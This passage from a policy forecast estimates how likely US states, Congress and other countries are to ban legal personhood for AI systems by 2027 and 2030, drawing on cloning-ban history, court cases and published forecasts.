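| 6 to 9 | 22% |
| 10 or more | 8% |

The outcome in the top row would require something like a federal law that stopped states from passing more bans, or a general loss of interest, while the outcome in the bottom row would probably require a shock.

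### Congress, the courts and other countries

Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, hopes that enough state bans will persuade Congress to pass a national one (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Eighteen state bans on cloning did not lead to a national ban. A separate bill on AI personhood would have to compete for time with subjects that voters care about more, so a ban is more likely to pass as a clause in a large AI bill or as a sentence added to the Dictionary Act, which defines "person" for federal statutes. Almost no member of Congress would vote against a large bill because of that provision, but someone would have to want it enough to add it, so I estimate the chance of a federal ban at 8 percent.

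The cloning record is the best guide to the chance of repeal. Counting one state-year for each state with a ban in force at the end of a year, cloning bans add up to about 200 state-years from 1997 to 2015. No legislature is known to have repealed a ban on cloning children in that time. The bans that lapsed had expiry dates, which the AI laws don't have. One common convention is to count zero events as half an event, which gives a repeal rate of 0.25 percent per state-year. The four existing AI bans and the expected new ones add up to about 25 state-years by the end of 2030, so the chance of at least one repeal by then is about 6 percent.

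Courts could raise that figure, because an organised group has already sued once, but the dismissal of the Utah lawsuit in May 2025 makes a quick defeat there unlikely. In a related dispute, Utah's legislature created a special panel of judges for constitutional lawsuits and tried to move three prominent cases to it, including a challenge to the state's abortion ban. The plaintiffs call this an overreach, and the Utah Supreme Court heard arguments in October (McKellar, 2026, *A panel of judges made to hear Utah constitutional lawsuits*). If the justices agree with the plaintiffs, they may also be more receptive to the claim that legislators cannot tell judges who may hold rights.

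A national ban abroad is much more likely than a federal one because there are nearly 200 countries and many are writing AI laws. One of them could include a sentence denying AI legal personhood without anyone elsewhere noticing. But no country is known to have done so yet, and the European Union saw no need to. The 25 percent figure is the least certain estimate in the table.

To ban building sentient AI, a legislature would have to take machine feelings seriously and then decide to prevent them. The federal bill on superintelligence, which would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), targets what AI systems can do, so it would not count here even if it passed.

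### What a shock would change

All of these estimates assume no dramatic event, but there were several during the cloning debate. One state passed a ban within a year of the news about Dolly, and two did in the year after Richard Seed's radio interview. At most one did in the year after the first cloned human embryos were announced in November 2001, and two or three did in the year after Clonaid's claim of December 2002. So at least three of the four events were followed by a new state ban within a year, but none by more than three. Two bans passed in each of the quieter years from 2004 to 2006.

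Court rulings seem to prompt legislation faster than announcements do, because they change the law at once. Britain's cloning ban and Alabama's protection for fertility clinics each passed within 19 days of a ruling. But legislators don't always respond when expected. After Everett voted to give a river legal rights, Washington's legislature let the bill against such rights die.

| Event | Chance of a new state ban within 12 months | Middle estimate of new bans in that time |
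|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1 |
| An American court treats an AI system as a party in its own right | 85% | 3 |
| A state's highest court recognises an animal's right to liberty | 75% | 2 |
| A leading developer declares one of its models sentient | 75% | 2 |

How soon a ban followed a ruling would depend heavily on the month of the ruling. Most legislatures are in session in February, so a ruling then could lead to a law within weeks. After a June ruling, many states would wait until January unless a governor called a special session. By then an appeal court might have reversed the ruling, as happened in Britain.

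An AI system in court is the least likely of the three shocks, with perhaps a 3 percent chance by the end of 2030. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told Kaste that the law could recognise AI systems as limited-purpose persons, and that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". But he meant a deliberate choice to let them sue, be sued and own shares, and judges have shown little interest in making that choice.

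Pressure could also come from prosecutors. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a man's alleged use of ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting. The attorney general said that a person who gave the same answers would face a murder charge. If a prosecutor tried to charge the software itself, legislators who worry about companies shifting blame to AI would have their first example.

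The animal cases are more likely to produce a shock, and a win for an elephant could easily lead to more AI bans, since Utah's ban covers both animals and AI. The record is discouraging. The elephants lost in Colorado, and Michigan's Supreme Court then declined in 2026 to hear a case about zoo chimpanzees, though Justice Elizabeth Welch would have taken it because of evidence that they can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). Two New York judges also dissented in favour of Happy the elephant (Davis, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*), so individual judges are clearly open to the argument. The elephant case before Hawaii's Supreme Court has perhaps a one in ten chance of success.

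It is harder to predict how legislatures would respond if a developer declared its AI sentient. No known statute followed when a Google engineer made that claim about LaMDA in 2022, but his employer did not share his view. If a company made the same claim officially, some legislators would rush to pass bans and others would want to protect the machine. The question could also reach the courts. Alexander and colleagues cite an essay by Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, who thinks that evidence of sentience might force the law to consider giving AI rights like those of humans or protections like those of animals.

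### What other forecasters have said

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether more states will ban AI personhood. Most existing forecasting questions are instead about whether AI will gain rights.

| Source and date | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Will AI gain legal rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the United States before 2035? | 22% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | When will an American court first rule that an AI is legally a person? | 2053 |
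| Manifold, December 2025 | Will federal law recognise AI property rights before 2040? | 38% |

The most useful forecast is Metaculus' *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, in which 213 forecasters gave a central estimate of 22 percent, with a range of 12 to 35 percent. A law against abusing chatbots would presumably satisfy the question without granting personhood, so 22 percent is roughly an upper limit on how likely those forecasters thought personhood was.

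The other two forecasts come from tiny markets on Manifold, where people bet play money. The expected date of 2053 in *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person?* seems rather late, because the question counts a ruling by any court, even if a higher court later overturns it. The probability in *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* seems too high. It is higher than the forecast probability that anyone in the country will grant AI any protection by 2035, and five extra years don't seem enough to explain the difference.

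In February and March 2025 Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked their 67 specialists about politics too, using "digital mind" to mean a computer system capable of subjective experience. For most of the political questions, respondents had to assume that someone creates the first one by 2040 and then describe the world ten years later. Their median answers were:

- a 70 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds will consistently claim civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote
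- 50 percent of citizens in favour of protecting digital minds from harm
- 30 percent of citizens in favour of civil rights for them
- a 37.5 percent chance that their rights become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics

If these answers are roughly right, personhood bans will stay popular even after many people accept that some machines have feelings, and legislators will find it easier to pass a cruelty law than to repeal a ban. The sample is probably skewed, so actual public support for AI personhood might be even lower.

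Caviola and Saad also asked respondents to rate a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), ignoring whether anyone could enforce it. The median was 5, and only 8 of 65 respondents thought it would be bad. Because respondents set enforcement aside, their approval is little reason to expect a law, and the estimate for a ban on building sentient AI stays at 3 percent.

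### What should move the numbers

| Forecast | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Another state ban by the end of 2027 | Ten or more states have bills by March; Oklahoma's Senate schedules one; Ohio's bill is refiled with its committee chairman still in charge | No bill has passed a chamber by the end of April |
| New bans by the end of 2030 | Two or more states pass bans in 2027; Democratic legislatures join in | A lobby for AI-run companies starts opposing bills; Congress overrides state AI laws in terms broad enough to include these |
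| Federal ban | A personhood clause appears in a major AI bill or a spending bill | Congress passes a broad AI law without one |
| Repeal or court defeat | A court allows a new challenge to go ahead; a state wants AI systems to carry liability themselves | Utah's Supreme Court sides with the legislature over the special panel |
| National ban elsewhere | A government publishes a draft AI law with such a clause; Argentina's AI-run companies cause a scandal | Large countries finish their AI laws without mentioning personhood |
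| Ban on building sentient AI | A legislative committee holds a hearing on such a bill; scientists agree on a test for sentience | More states declare AI non-sentient |

The 2027 forecast should change quickly during the year. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee all completed their laws in March or April, and North Dakota's legislature also finishes in spring. Most legislatures will have adjourned by the end of June 2027, so if no state has passed a ban by then, the chance of a ban that year should drop from 60 percent to about 12 percent.
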